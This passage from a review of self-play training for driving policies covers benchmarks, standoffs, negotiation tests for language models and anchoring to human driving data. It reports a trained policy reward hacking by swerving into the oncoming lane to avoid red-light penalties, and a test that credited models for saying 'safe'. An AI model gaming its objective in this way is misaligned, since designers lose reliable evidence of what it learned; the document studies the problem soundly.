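In the other 16%, the car drove around the line. Each line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so a car could move into the oncoming lane, pass the light and return without touching the line. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Driving against the lane's direction is penalized, but even at the highest weights the penalty is only about 0.25 per second, compared with 1 for crossing a red line. If that penalty applies as soon as the car enters the oncoming lane, a detour of less than four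 seconds still incurs a smaller penalty than running the light. Pal and colleagues' cars could not do this in their signal experiments because they drove on fixed tracks.

Sisask and colleagues suggest fixing this by penalising a car for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane it uses. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, since as far as they can tell its lights and penalty worked in much the same way.

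### When neither car moves

The policies got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some, a car stopped halfway through a tight turn it had room to complete. The others were the failed negotiations described earlier, in which the car pulled out to pass, met an oncoming scripted vehicle, and neither cleared the road. CARLA ends a route after 180 seconds without any action, so a car in such a standoff doesn't finish its route.

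The policies had learned to drive among copies of themselves, which could also adjust when two cars met head-on, but CARLA's scripted vehicles did not. Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason their policies did worse than Gigaflow's is that they relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

Some of the crashes fit this explanation. In Waymax, where IDM cars made up the traffic, the researchers reviewed 56 failures. In 11% of them, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In CARLA, the better of the two policies had 15 collisions with other vehicles. Three happened while its car was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two happened because its car failed to yield at a four-way stop.

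Lack of memory may contribute to the standoffs. The better policy is a Transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every observed object to every other. It receives only the current situation, so its decision to wait or go cannot depend on how long it has been facing the other vehicle. However, the team's other policy has a memory and got stuck more often, about 0.6 times per kilometre on CARLA's test routes compared with 0.14 for the Transformer. It also drove worse in several other respects, so a fairer test would give the Transformer a memory and change nothing else.

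The self-play policy of Wei and colleagues also hesitated, running out of time in 23.1% of cases on tasks chosen for heavy interaction. Training on successful retries resolved 45.9% of these cases, while the same amount of ordinary self-play resolved only 4.9%. More ordinary self-play may therefore do little to resolve the standoffs in CARLA. Adding some rule-based vehicles to training, as Wu and colleagues did, might help more, because the policy would also meet vehicles it cannot count on to adapt.

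### One careless driver or two

All the tests above used drivers with the same, highest collision weight. To see what happens when drivers differ, Sisask and colleagues analysed collisions from the last tenth of the Transformer's training, when the weights were still random. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 accounted for 8% of collisions, although they made up only 1% of pairs. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a weight that low. If the 49% includes the pairs in which both did, the figures work out like this:

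| Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate relative to the average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

Pairs with one careless driver crashed about 3.6 times as often as pairs with none, and pairs with two crashed about 13 times as often. So having one careful driver prevents many of the crashes that two careless drivers would have, but far from all. When one driver had a low weight, the other's exact weight made little difference. The researchers suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort and that there is a limit to what one driver can do alone.

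The real effect may be smaller than the measured one, because a collision ended the trip only for drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more. Drivers with lower weights could carry on and crash again.

The collision counts also don't show whether careless drivers get to go first. Rerunning the 63 scenes with a careful car on one road and a careless car on the other, then swapping them, could test this. If the careless car usually went first from either road, the careful car would be responding to the other's driving style.

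### Would more training produce legal priority?

The Transformer has about 640,000 adjustable parameters, around a tenth as many as Gigaflow's networks. It trained on 57 years of driving, while Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used about 9,500 years. Sisask and colleagues think longer training and larger networks could help, although network size made little difference in their early trials.

Greater scale might well reduce the crashes and standoffs, but it is less clear why it would teach the cars to follow legal priority. They already avoided every collision in the 63 scenes, and among copies of the same driver, a consistent rule such as "whoever is nearer goes first" works as well as "the main road goes first". Training would favour the legal rule only if it led to fewer crashes or shorter delays, or if some of the other drivers already followed it.

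Gigaflow's results leave the question open. Its policy hardly ever ran a stop sign in CARLA, but Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements in its paper about whether the training penalised crossing stop lines. If it did, the policy learned to stop there in response to the penalty. The two systems were also trained on different maps, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scale.

The Tartu tests of traffic rules cover a single trained policy in the city where it trained. Another training run might produce a different right-of-way order at the same intersections. The researchers tested only the Transformer this way because judging the scenes by hand took a lot of work.

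The cars also had perfect information about every vehicle around them. This may be why the stop lines did not help them, since Pal and colleagues' cars relied more on traffic signals when their sensors were noisy and the roads were crowded. Sisask and colleagues say that a policy for a real car will have to train with hidden vehicles and detection errors. Repeating the hidden-line test after such training would show whether the cars start to use the lines when they cannot reliably see each other in time.

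## Changing the other drivers: BehaviorBench

Sisask and colleagues suspected that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. BehaviorBench, a set of tests that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in May 2026, checks for this kind of reliance by running the same policy on the same roads in eight kinds of traffic. Its researchers conclude that cars trained by plain self-play overfit to their co-players, meaning they learn habits that work with the drivers they practised with but fail with others. The results support only a weaker version of that conclusion.

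### High scores without negotiation

On val14, the nuPlan scenes where TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100, a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) scores 92.13. At each step, PDM does the following:

1. It assumes that every other car will keep its current velocity for the next four seconds.
2. It uses the IDM formula to generate 15 ways of driving along its lane, with different target speeds.
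3. It scores each one for safety, progress and comfort, and drives the best.

PDM cannot change lanes, and its forecast does not account for how its own driving might affect others. It can yield but cannot negotiate. It still scores within about two points of TerraZero on val14, so a high score there is not evidence that a policy can negotiate.

### A thousand crowded scenes

The researchers looked for harder scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They gave each scene an interactivity score:

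interactivity = m · sum of [weight · min(amount / threshold, 1)]

The multiplier m is 1 if the car has to turn or change lanes to reach its destination, and 0.5 otherwise. The amounts come from the recording:

| Feature of the scene | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the car's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with a collision less than 3 seconds away | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the car's acceleration, weighted by how close others are | 0.15 | 60 |
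| Changes in its steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the destination | 0.10 | 100 |

A scene that reaches half of every threshold scores 0.5 if the car has to turn and 0.25 if it can go straight. The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes form the Interactive1k set, and another 1,000 drawn at random form Random1k.

Among IDM cars, PDM reached its destination in 68% of the random scenes but only 25% of the interactive ones. Some of that drop has little to do with negotiation, because the selection favours scenes that require a turn or a lane change, and PDM can't change lanes.

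The formula also identifies crowded scenes more reliably than disputes over who goes first, because it counts two paths as crossing even if the cars passed the same spot several seconds apart.

### Scoring a planner

In each scene, the planner under test drives one car. Its score is

score = no at-fault collision × stayed on the road × reached the destination × (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · lane alignment + 0.3 · lane centring)

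The first three factors are either 0 or 1, so any failure reduces the score to zero. The terms in brackets range from 0 to 1 and measure driving style. The researchers average the scores over all scenes and multiply by 100.

The main self-play planner was trained with PPO, using a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. This reward did not encourage smooth driving. In interactive scenes with copies of itself, the planner averaged 0.25 for comfort, 0.73 for alignment and 0.64 for centring, which combine to about 0.61. Its score could hardly have exceeded 61 even if it had completed every trip.

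The formula has no term for delay to the planner or to anyone else. A planner that pushes in and makes three cars brake hard loses nothing if it gets through without a crash.

### Eight kinds of traffic

Four of the eight kinds of traffic are copies of the self-play planner, IDM cars, recorded human drivers in log replay, and cars driven by SMART, a small network that learned to imitate recorded traffic. SMART predicts half a second of movement at a time, so it can react to the planner.

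The other four kinds of traffic come from a second self-play policy, which the team trained with reward conditioning. The aggressive setting has a collision weight of 0.2, while the normal and cautious settings both have a weight of 3. "Cautious" here largely means slow, because a cautious driver must slow to below 5 m/s to be rewarded for reaching its destination, compared with 20 m/s for a normal one. The last kind of traffic mixes the three styles.

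The table gives results for Interactive1k. The planners PDM and SMART never trained with self-play cars, so PDM's results help separate the effect of familiarity with those cars from the effect of the traffic's difficulty.

| Other drivers | Self-play planner: score | Self-play planner: reached destination | Self-play planner: at-fault collisions | PDM: score | PDM: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
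| Copies of the self-play planner | 59.53 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 29.06 | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 33.98 | 0.6% |
| Normal | 54.05 | 88.8% | 3.4% | 29.55 | 0.7% |
| Mixed styles | 51.46 | 86.8% | 3.1% | 24.55 | 1.1% |
| SMART | 48.50 | 81.5% | 4.6% | 30.43 | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.69 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 23.99 | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 76.0% | 5.9% | 16.54 | 1.0% |
| Replayed humans | 38.81 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 20.60 | 3.1% |

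The self-play planner scored 13 points lower among IDM cars than among copies of itself, and 21 points lower among replayed humans. Its driving style barely changed, so nearly all of the drop came from trips it failed to complete. It still beat PDM in every kind of traffic, but lost to PDM in every kind in Random1k, where there is less to negotiate.

### How much of the gap is easier traffic?

Other planners also do better among self-play cars than among IDM cars. PDM's score rises from 23.99 to 29.06, SMART's from 27.72 to 33.29, and an IDM planner's from 15.05 to 20.52. Familiarity cannot explain these gains of 5 to 6 points. If easier traffic helped the self-play planner by the same amount, familiarity could account for the remaining 7 or so points of its 13-point gain.

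That subtraction is rough, and in relative terms the self-play planner's 28% gain is unremarkable, since PDM gained 21% and the IDM planner 36%. Failed trips are better evidence that familiarity matters. The self-play planner failed to reach its destination in 20% of scenes among IDM cars but only 3% among its copies, while PDM's failures fell only from 75% to 69%. But PDM may have failed many of its trips for reasons that no change in traffic could fix, such as being unable to make a lane change.

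Self-play traffic may be easier because the simulator removes a car as soon as it reaches its destination, crashes or leaves the road. When cars finish their trips quickly, the remaining cars have more room. This would also explain why both planners did well among aggressive drivers and badly among cautious ones. Counting the cars still near the planner after a few seconds would test the idea.

The result among aggressive drivers also makes it less likely that the self-play planner had overfitted to a private convention shared with its own copies, like the choice of left or right that Muglich and colleagues' pairs settled on. The aggressive drivers come from a different training run with a different reward, so a planner that relied on such a convention should have done much worse with them. It did almost as well, causing nine collisions in 1,000 scenes, compared with five among its copies.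 More likely, it had adapted to brisk traffic and had trouble with slower cars.

### Collisions during training

The team also tested the planner at intervals during training, up to 10¹¹ steps, or about 317 years of driving. Its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among self-play cars, but among IDM cars it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. Another self-play planner, whose reward also covered comfort and lane keeping, showed the same pattern with a wider gap.

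These curves are clearer evidence of overfitting than the scores. The IDM cars follow the same formula in every test, so what makes them difficult doesn't change. If more self-play had taught the planner to avoid collisions in general, its collision rate among IDM cars should have kept falling. The at-fault collision rate also excludes comfort, lane keeping and trips that time out behind slow traffic.

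Easier traffic may still explain part of the gap between the two curves. PDM and SMART also had lower at-fault collision rates among self-play cars than among IDM cars (0.9% against 1.7% for PDM, and 3.5% against 14.3% for SMART). The self-play planner's rate differed by a factor of eight, compared with two for PDM and four for SMART. Familiarity probably accounts for some of the difference, but it's hard to say how much.

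The curves also cover only plain self-play at a moderate scale. Gigaflow's drivers practised for about 30 times as long, with varied driving styles.

The rule for assigning fault misses some failed negotiations. A planner is at fault if it drives into a stopped car or a car ahead of it, but it is at fault for side-on contact only during a lane change. If it pushes into a crossing and another car hits its side, it is not considered at fault, although the run still fails.

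Such cases might be common. About 15% of the self-play planner's runs among IDM cars failed without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with about 2% among copies of itself. These runs either ended in a collision that was not counted as the planner's fault or ran out of time. They account for most of the difference in completed trips, but the published figures do not separate the two causes. Separating them would show whether the planner was too pushy for IDM cars or got stuck behind them.

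### Why replayed drivers cannot negotiate

The self-play planner caused a collision in 21.2% of scenes with replayed human drivers. This shows that it often relies on other cars to react, though a real human driver in the same position might well have reacted.

Suppose a recorded driver merged after four seconds because the car behind slowed down. If the planner reaches the merge two seconds later than that driver did, the replayed car still slows down at the original moment, before the planner is there to use the gap, and then closes it. Creeping forward or signaling won't change what the replayed car does.

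Replay therefore favours planners that drive like the person in the recording. SMART, which imitates recorded traffic, scored higher among replayed humans (37.65) than in any of the other seven kinds of traffic, while the self-play planner had its lowest score there. BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, so the planner may meet replayed drivers crossing on a green light it cannot see.

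### Would more varied training help?

A possible remedy is to vary the driving styles a planner encounters in training, as Gigaflow and TerraZero did. TerraZero scored 70.87 on InterPlan's 80 scenes, while BehaviorBench's self-play planner, trained on nuPlan maps for this comparison, scored 42.10.

Much of that gap has other causes. BehaviorBench's planner scored 11 out of 100 for comfort and 61 for driving in the right direction, and its reward covered neither. It scored 90 for avoiding at-fault collisions, not far below TerraZero's 95.5 on the larger set of InterPlan scenes. IDM cars also make up InterPlan's traffic, and TerraZero had trained among them and in similar scenes. Wu and colleagues did not run BehaviorBench's own tests.

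Gigaflow is better evidence that varied self-play can carry over to unfamiliar traffic, because its policy had not trained with IDM cars. It scored 93.8 on val14, where BehaviorBench's planner scored 67.24. But the two systems differ in their rewards and amount of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of varied driving styles.

BehaviorBench already has what a direct test would need. The test would use its reward-conditioned policy as the planner in all eight kinds of traffic and compare its collisions with those of the plain self-play planner. BehaviorBench reports using the policy as a planner only among IDM cars, where the aggressive setting had the most collisions and the cautious setting had slightly more than the normal one. The paper suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke dangerous encounters.

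Another remedy is to check the learned policy's choices before acting on them. The team built a hybrid planner that normally drives like PDM. If all 15 of PDM's options look unsafe or make no progress, the hybrid projects the self-play policy's eight most likely actions one second ahead and picks the best. Among IDM cars, this cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the planner reached its destination less often (in 67% of scenes instead of 80%). Among replayed humans, it still caused a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

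The hybrid did worse in interactive scenes when it looked further ahead. The researchers attribute this to its assumption that other cars won't react to what it does, which makes it too cautious in dense traffic. If they are right, a planner that accounted for other drivers' likely responses should do better.

### What a benchmark can register

*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compared self-play with training a single car among scripted traffic. In single-car training, the policy learned among vehicles that followed recordings or the IDM formula. In self-play, it also controlled up to ten other vehicles in each scene. If self-play teaches a car to negotiate, one might expect it to outperform single-car training.

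The Xiaomi team tested both on three sets of nuPlan scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with IDM traffic. Across the six tests, the single-car policy averaged 93.01 and the best self-play policy averaged 93.11, with each ahead in three. Three other self-play versions, trained with added disturbances or data augmentation, averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. The results show no consistent advantage for either approach, and the training runs also differed in length and in the number of parallel worlds.

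The team blames the benchmark, arguing that IDM traffic does not reward more natural interaction. This is plausible, especially since the single-car policy had trained in the same two kinds of traffic that the tests used. It is also possible that self-play added little. Xiaomi chose the self-play version for a small fleet of real cars, but the report does not compare the two versions on the road.

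In a separate experiment in the same report, adding a reward term for obeying red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered the policy's score in all six tests. The benchmark doesn't penalise running a red light, so its scores didn't reflect the improvement.

Changing the traffic can also change which planners look best. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with learned cars that react lowered the scores of rule-based planners, raised those of learned planners and changed the rankings. Whether learned traffic raises or lowers a planner's score seems to depend on the traffic and the scenes. In BehaviorBench, PDM did better among SMART's learned cars than among IDM cars in the interactive scenes, but worse in the random ones.

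A benchmark can measure negotiation only if the other drivers respond to the planner and the score depends on how the encounter turns out for both. BehaviorBench partly meets the first condition with its learned traffic, but it records whether the planner got through, not who went first or how the encounter affected the other driver. Since one network can drive in several styles, researchers could rerun the benchmark's scenes and change only the oncoming car's style.

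### Hidden intentions in a text-based test

Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, built a test along these lines for language models. Every half second of simulated time, the model reads a description of the road users' positions, speeds and recent movements. It replies with an acceleration and a manoeuvre, such as proceed, yield or stop. The test has three scenarios:

- At an intersection, another car either drives through or brakes to let the model go.
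- A pedestrian either crosses the road or lurches towards it and stops short.
- On a slip road, a car in the lane the model wants to join either makes room or does not.

The simulator sets the other road user's intention at the start of each run and hides it from the model. The right action depends on that intention, so no fixed policy works every time. Kumar kept a scenario only if a simple scripted expert that watches the other road user beat policies that always proceed or always stop. This guards against the problem with val14, where a planner could score well without negotiating.

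An earlier version gave models credit for using words such as "safe" and "yield" in their explanations. Kumar dropped this because a model could earn the credit without driving any better. The test now scores what the model does, and a separate measure compares its manoeuvres with the other road user's hidden intention.

The table gives success rates over 200 runs per scenario.

| Driver | Intersection | Pedestrian | Merge |
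|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% |
| Always proceed | 49% | 61% | 64% |

The scripted expert succeeded every time with the pedestrian and at the merge. Kumar gives its success rate at the intersection as 89% in one place and 100% in another, so it is unclear whether the best models beat it there.

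At the merge, every model did worse than a policy that always proceeds. DeepSeek did best at the intersection and worst with the pedestrian, where it ran out of time in 65% of runs. It often braked for a pedestrian who was only feinting, then edged forward without clearing the crossing. The learned cars in Tartu and in Wei and colleagues' experiments also got stuck after avoiding a crash.

Reading the other driver correctly did not always lead to a successful run. At the intersection, Mistral Small chose the right manoeuvre 92% of the time but succeeded in only 58% of runs. Stopping wasn't a safe fallback either, since about half of the intersection runs under the always-stop policy ended in a collision.

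In the hardest version of the intersection test, the other car bluffs by braking gently, as if yielding, and then speeds up once the model's car starts to move. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% in the basic version to 40%, and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%. Gemini's stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had committed.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores don't reliably show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The test also covers only part of negotiation. The other car reacts to the model's approach, but its intention is fixed from the start. If it is set to go first, it will, however early or firmly the model moves. Making the other car more likely to yield when the model commits early would test whether models can influence another driver as well as infer that driver's intention.

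## Whether learned conventions fit human drivers

Of the eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench, the self-play planner did worst with replayed human drivers. This is partly because recordings cannot react, but the planner may also have learned habits that people do not share. Self-play rewards a car for coordinating with copies of itself, and the copies can do this in ways that no human driver would expect.

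### More than one convention works

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) demonstrated the problem with a simple traffic game in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. The reward had no term for keeping to either side, and over 20 training runs the agents developed two incompatible conventions, keeping left in some runs and right in others.

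The researchers then added 20 observations of agents that already followed one of the conventions, two for each agent. These were enough to steer self-play to the same side, but far too few to learn the game by imitation alone.

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that such data enlarges the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. The data only has to influence which convention the cars adopt, because they learn the rest from the reward. Suppose two cars score 1 for keeping to the same side and −1 otherwise, and each keeps right with probability p. The expected score is 2p − 1 for keeping right and 1 − 2p for keeping left, so training leads the cars to keep right only if p starts above 0.5. If they also get a bonus of 0.4 for keeping right, to match the observed drivers, keeping right scores higher when 2p −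 1 + 0.4 > 1 − 2p, or p > 0.4. With a bonus of more than 2, they would learn to keep right from any starting point.

Some differences between self-play cars and people are not conventions in Lewis's sense, because people could not adopt the cars' behavior even if everyone else did. For example, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that cars surrounded by copies of themselves may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

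### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human driving data it takes to shift self-play towards human habits. They kept the sparse reward for arriving safely and added the human data in two steps.

First, they trained an imitation policy, called the anchor. They took 200 nine-second recordings from the Waymo dataset, 30 minutes in all, and used only the path of the recording car, which an expert was driving by hand. For every tenth of a second, they worked out which action in the simulator would reproduce the recorded movement, and trained the anchor to give that action a high probability. The anchor drove poorly, completing only 37% of trips without crashing or leaving the road when the cars around it replayed recorded human driving.

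Second, they trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor. Training maximises

PPO's usual objective − 0.075 × average departure from the anchor

departure = sum over all actions of [anchor's probability × log(anchor's probability / policy's probability)]

Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 in some situation and otherwise carries on. A policy that brakes half the time has a departure of 0.19. One that brakes 5% of the time has a departure of 1.91, about ten times as much. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy almost never does something the anchor often does. The average covers the situations the policy itself gets into, including ones the recorded driver never faced.

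Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The table gives results for 10,000 recorded scenes that the policies had not trained on.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | All collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
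| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data did not reduce them further. However, the policy left the road more often, so the share of trips it completed without either failure hardly changed (96.7% without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes).

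Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because a slower car is more likely to be hit from behind by recorded cars, which cannot brake to avoid it.

At-fault collisions also became less severe with human data. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% to 2%.

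The method also depends on recorded scenes for its starting positions and destinations, and it used up to 50,000 scenes. With only 10 scenes and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

### From threading gaps to waiting

Cornelisse and colleagues illustrate a scene in which the policy trained without human data drives through narrow gaps between other vehicles, while the policy trained with human data waits for them to pass. In their videos, the second policy also keeps longer following distances, avoids cutting in and yields at intersections, but the researchers do not count how often it does these things.

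Trips were quicker without human data, averaging 3.8 seconds rather than 6.4. Because of discounting, the sparse reward gives a car a strong reason to hurry, which the anchor partly counteracts.

The new politeness may therefore come from slower driving in general, rather than from learning more about how people settle who goes first. The fall in collisions among copies, from 1.0% to 0.2%, also supports this explanation. Copies already share whatever convention they have learned, so a mismatch with people cannot explain why they crashed or why human data helped.

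Other results suggest that the policy did learn something specific to human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed the most other paths. Trained without human data, the policy caused a collision in 4.9% of runs with replayed humans and 3.8% of runs with IDM cars. Adding 30 minutes or more of human driving to the training data lowered the collision rate by 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points with replayed humans, but by only 0.2 to 1.6 points with IDM cars. If the policy had only become more cautious, the two rates should have fallen by about the same amount. But each figure has a margin of error of around half a point, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

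A cleaner test would be to train a policy without human data but with a weaker discount, like Gigaflow's, until its trips took as long as the anchored policy's. If it caused just as few collisions with replayed humans, patience would explain the improvement.

### An earlier anchor and a larger one

The forerunner, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 2024 human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), also used 30 minutes of human driving and a penalty for departing from an imitation policy, but it trained on only 200 scenes. On those scenes, a policy trained without human data collided 4% of the time when the other cars were copies of itself and 24% when they were replayed human drivers. For HR-PPO, the rate rose from 3% to 10%.

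In the 2026 study, the same replacement raised collisions only from 1.0% to 2.7% for a policy trained without any human driving data. That policy had practised for over 100 times as many steps, on far more varied scenes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different simulators and chose the tested car differently. Still, more practice on more varied scenes seems to have removed most of the trouble with replayed drivers, and the anchor removed some of what was left.

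In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a model of human driving that is about 50 times larger than the driving policy. This reference model belongs to the same family as SMART, the imitation network in BehaviorBench, and learned from about 500,000 recorded scenes. It observes every vehicle in the scene, while the driving policy observes only its own surroundings. At every step, the reference model gives a separate set of action probabilities for each vehicle, so each one receives immediate feedback on its own driving.

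SPACeR uses this feedback in two ways. It rewards a vehicle for choosing actions that the reference model considers likely, and it penalises departure from the model's probabilities. The penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one in the 2026 study:

departure = sum over all actions of [policy's probability × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)]

This is largest when the policy often does something that people hardly ever do.

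The penalty accounted for nearly all the gain in realism. On a 0-to-1 scale of resemblance to human traffic, a policy trained only to reach its destination safely scored 0.70. Adding the reward for likely actions lowered the score to 0.69, while adding the penalty instead raised it to 0.73. The researchers suggest that people do many different things in the same situation, so rewarding the most likely action is a poor way to make a policy drive like them. When they kept the penalty but removed the reward for reaching the destination, the score rose to 0.74.

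A poor reference model worked almost as well as a good one. A reference model that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game, the policy did not need to learn the whole task from human data.

### How the realism score works

These scores come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set up to measure how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Scoring has four steps:

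1. The simulated drivers receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and continue it for 8 seconds, 32 times over.
2. For each road user, the challenge sorts the simulated values of nine measurements, such as speed, into histograms.
3. It checks how common the recorded values are in each histogram and averages the result over time.
4. It combines the nine results into a weighted average.

The average over time is geometric. If a recorded car spends half its time at a speed that makes up 50% of the simulated values and half at a speed that makes up 12.5%, its result for speed is the square root of 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.25.

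Four of the measurements are kinematic (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), and two concern the map (distance to the road edge and leaving the road). The interactive measurements are the distance to the nearest object, collisions, and the time until a collision if nothing changes. As *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes, unrealistic cars may follow too closely or leave unnaturally large gaps, and the distance measurement reflects both. In the 2024 edition, the interactive measurements count for 45% of the score, the map measurements for 35% and the kinematic measurements for 20%.

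A perfect score is impossible. In the 2023 edition, 32 exact copies of the recording scored only 0.722, because even one car's real speeds and distances span several histogram bars.

### Self-play with and without human data

Wu and colleagues compared TerraZero with other systems on vehicles in the 2024 edition, taking the other systems' results from the SPACeR study.

| System | Human driving data | Realism | Interactive part | Collisions |
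|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with PPO | None | 0.710 | 0.751 | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | Imitation policy as anchor | 0.716 | 0.756 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | Large imitation model as anchor | 0.741 | 0.779 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.797 | 0.6% |
| SMART | Trained by imitation | 0.720 | 0.725 | 17% |
| CAT-K (SMART with further training in simulation) | Trained by imitation | 0.766 | 0.792 | 6% |

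HR-PPO scored barely higher than plain self-play, even though its anchor here was trained on the full Waymo dataset rather than 30 minutes of it. SPACeR did clearly better, but TerraZero matched it without any human driving data, so a high score does not require an anchor. TerraZero's reward instead includes many human conventions, such as driving in the lane's direction and pausing at stop signs.

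Human data made a bigger difference for pedestrians and cyclists. SPACeR scored 0.729 for them, TerraZero 0.688, HR-PPO 0.668 and plain self-play 0.648. This may be because it is harder to write down how people walk than how they should drive.

In the 2023 edition, TerraZero scored 0.632 and Gigaflow 0.619, both without human driving data. TerraZero did better on collisions but worse on distance to the nearest object (0.27, against 0.32 for Gigaflow and 0.49 for the recordings). Its lead on the interactive part of the 2024 edition may likewise come from crashing less often rather than from leaving more human-like gaps.

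Cornelisse and colleagues ran the challenge themselves on a different selection of scenes from the one in the table. They found that 30 minutes of human driving data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and that more data did not raise it further.

### Why a realistic score does not prove negotiation

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* defines human-likeness as blending in, meaning that a policy's behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. The assumption is that such a policy is more likely to coordinate well with people on real roads.

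A simulated driver can match the statistics of recorded driving without responding to anyone. In the 2023 comparison, copies of the recording got the highest score, 0.722, even though they would follow the same paths whatever the other cars did. Cars that never moved scored 0.501, partly because so many recorded vehicles are stationary.

The score also does not require events to happen at the same moments as in the recording. It therefore doesn't penalize a driver who yields a second later than the recorded one did, but it is also insensitive to the order of moves, which defines a negotiation. None of the three interactive measurements shows which car went first or whether either changed course because of the other.

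Models that imitate human drivers closely can still coordinate poorly with each other. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, a fine-tuned SMART model had the highest realism score, at 0.755. When it controlled every vehicle in a scene, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% for a policy trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data.

The score sometimes penalises good driving. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues show scenes in which sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, and simulated cars received a low score for avoiding the collision. In another scene, the recorded car turned into a parking lot. The simulated car drove safely straight on and received a lower score on the map-based part.

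### Recorded people and live ones

Tests with replayed human drivers come closer to measuring coordination, since the car has to get through traffic that real people produced. But Montali and colleagues warn that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones, while IDM cars are too accommodating.

A policy can also do well among replayed human drivers without ever training with drivers who react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among recorded drivers. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of test scenes with replayed humans, a lower rate than any of the self-play policies. Among copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

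Replay also favours waiting. A recorded driver never stops to let the car through, so the car can safely wait until everyone has passed. A real driver might stop too, and then neither would move. The change from driving through gaps to waiting could therefore reduce collisions in replay but cause standoffs with real drivers.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that SPACeR's cars react. They scored several dozen planners in recorded traffic, CAT-K traffic and SPACeR traffic. The SPACeR scores correlated less with the recorded-traffic scores than the CAT-K scores did, which the researchers interpret as a sign that SPACeR's cars are more reactive. That is plausible, but traffic that behaved strangely would also lower the correlation.

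All of these tests check whether the car can cope with people's driving, but not whether people can cope with the car's, for example by recognising from its movement that it is about to go. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real-world driving can truly establish compatibility with human drivers, and suggest virtual reality as a substitute. Their study, SPACeR and the June 2026 study report no tests with live drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues point to the board game Diplomacy, where the same kind of anchoring helped agents coordinate with human partners.

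Such an experiment is feasible, since Cooper and colleagues had people drive alongside a virtual automated car in 2019. Volunteers in a driving simulator could meet the policies trained with and without human data at a narrow gap, without knowing which was which. The researchers would record who went first, how long the two took to settle that and how hard each braked. They should also include a policy trained without human data but slowed to the average speed of the one trained with it. If volunteers settled encounters faster with the policy trained on human data than with the slowed one, it would have learned something about human conventions from that data, as well as to drive more slowly.
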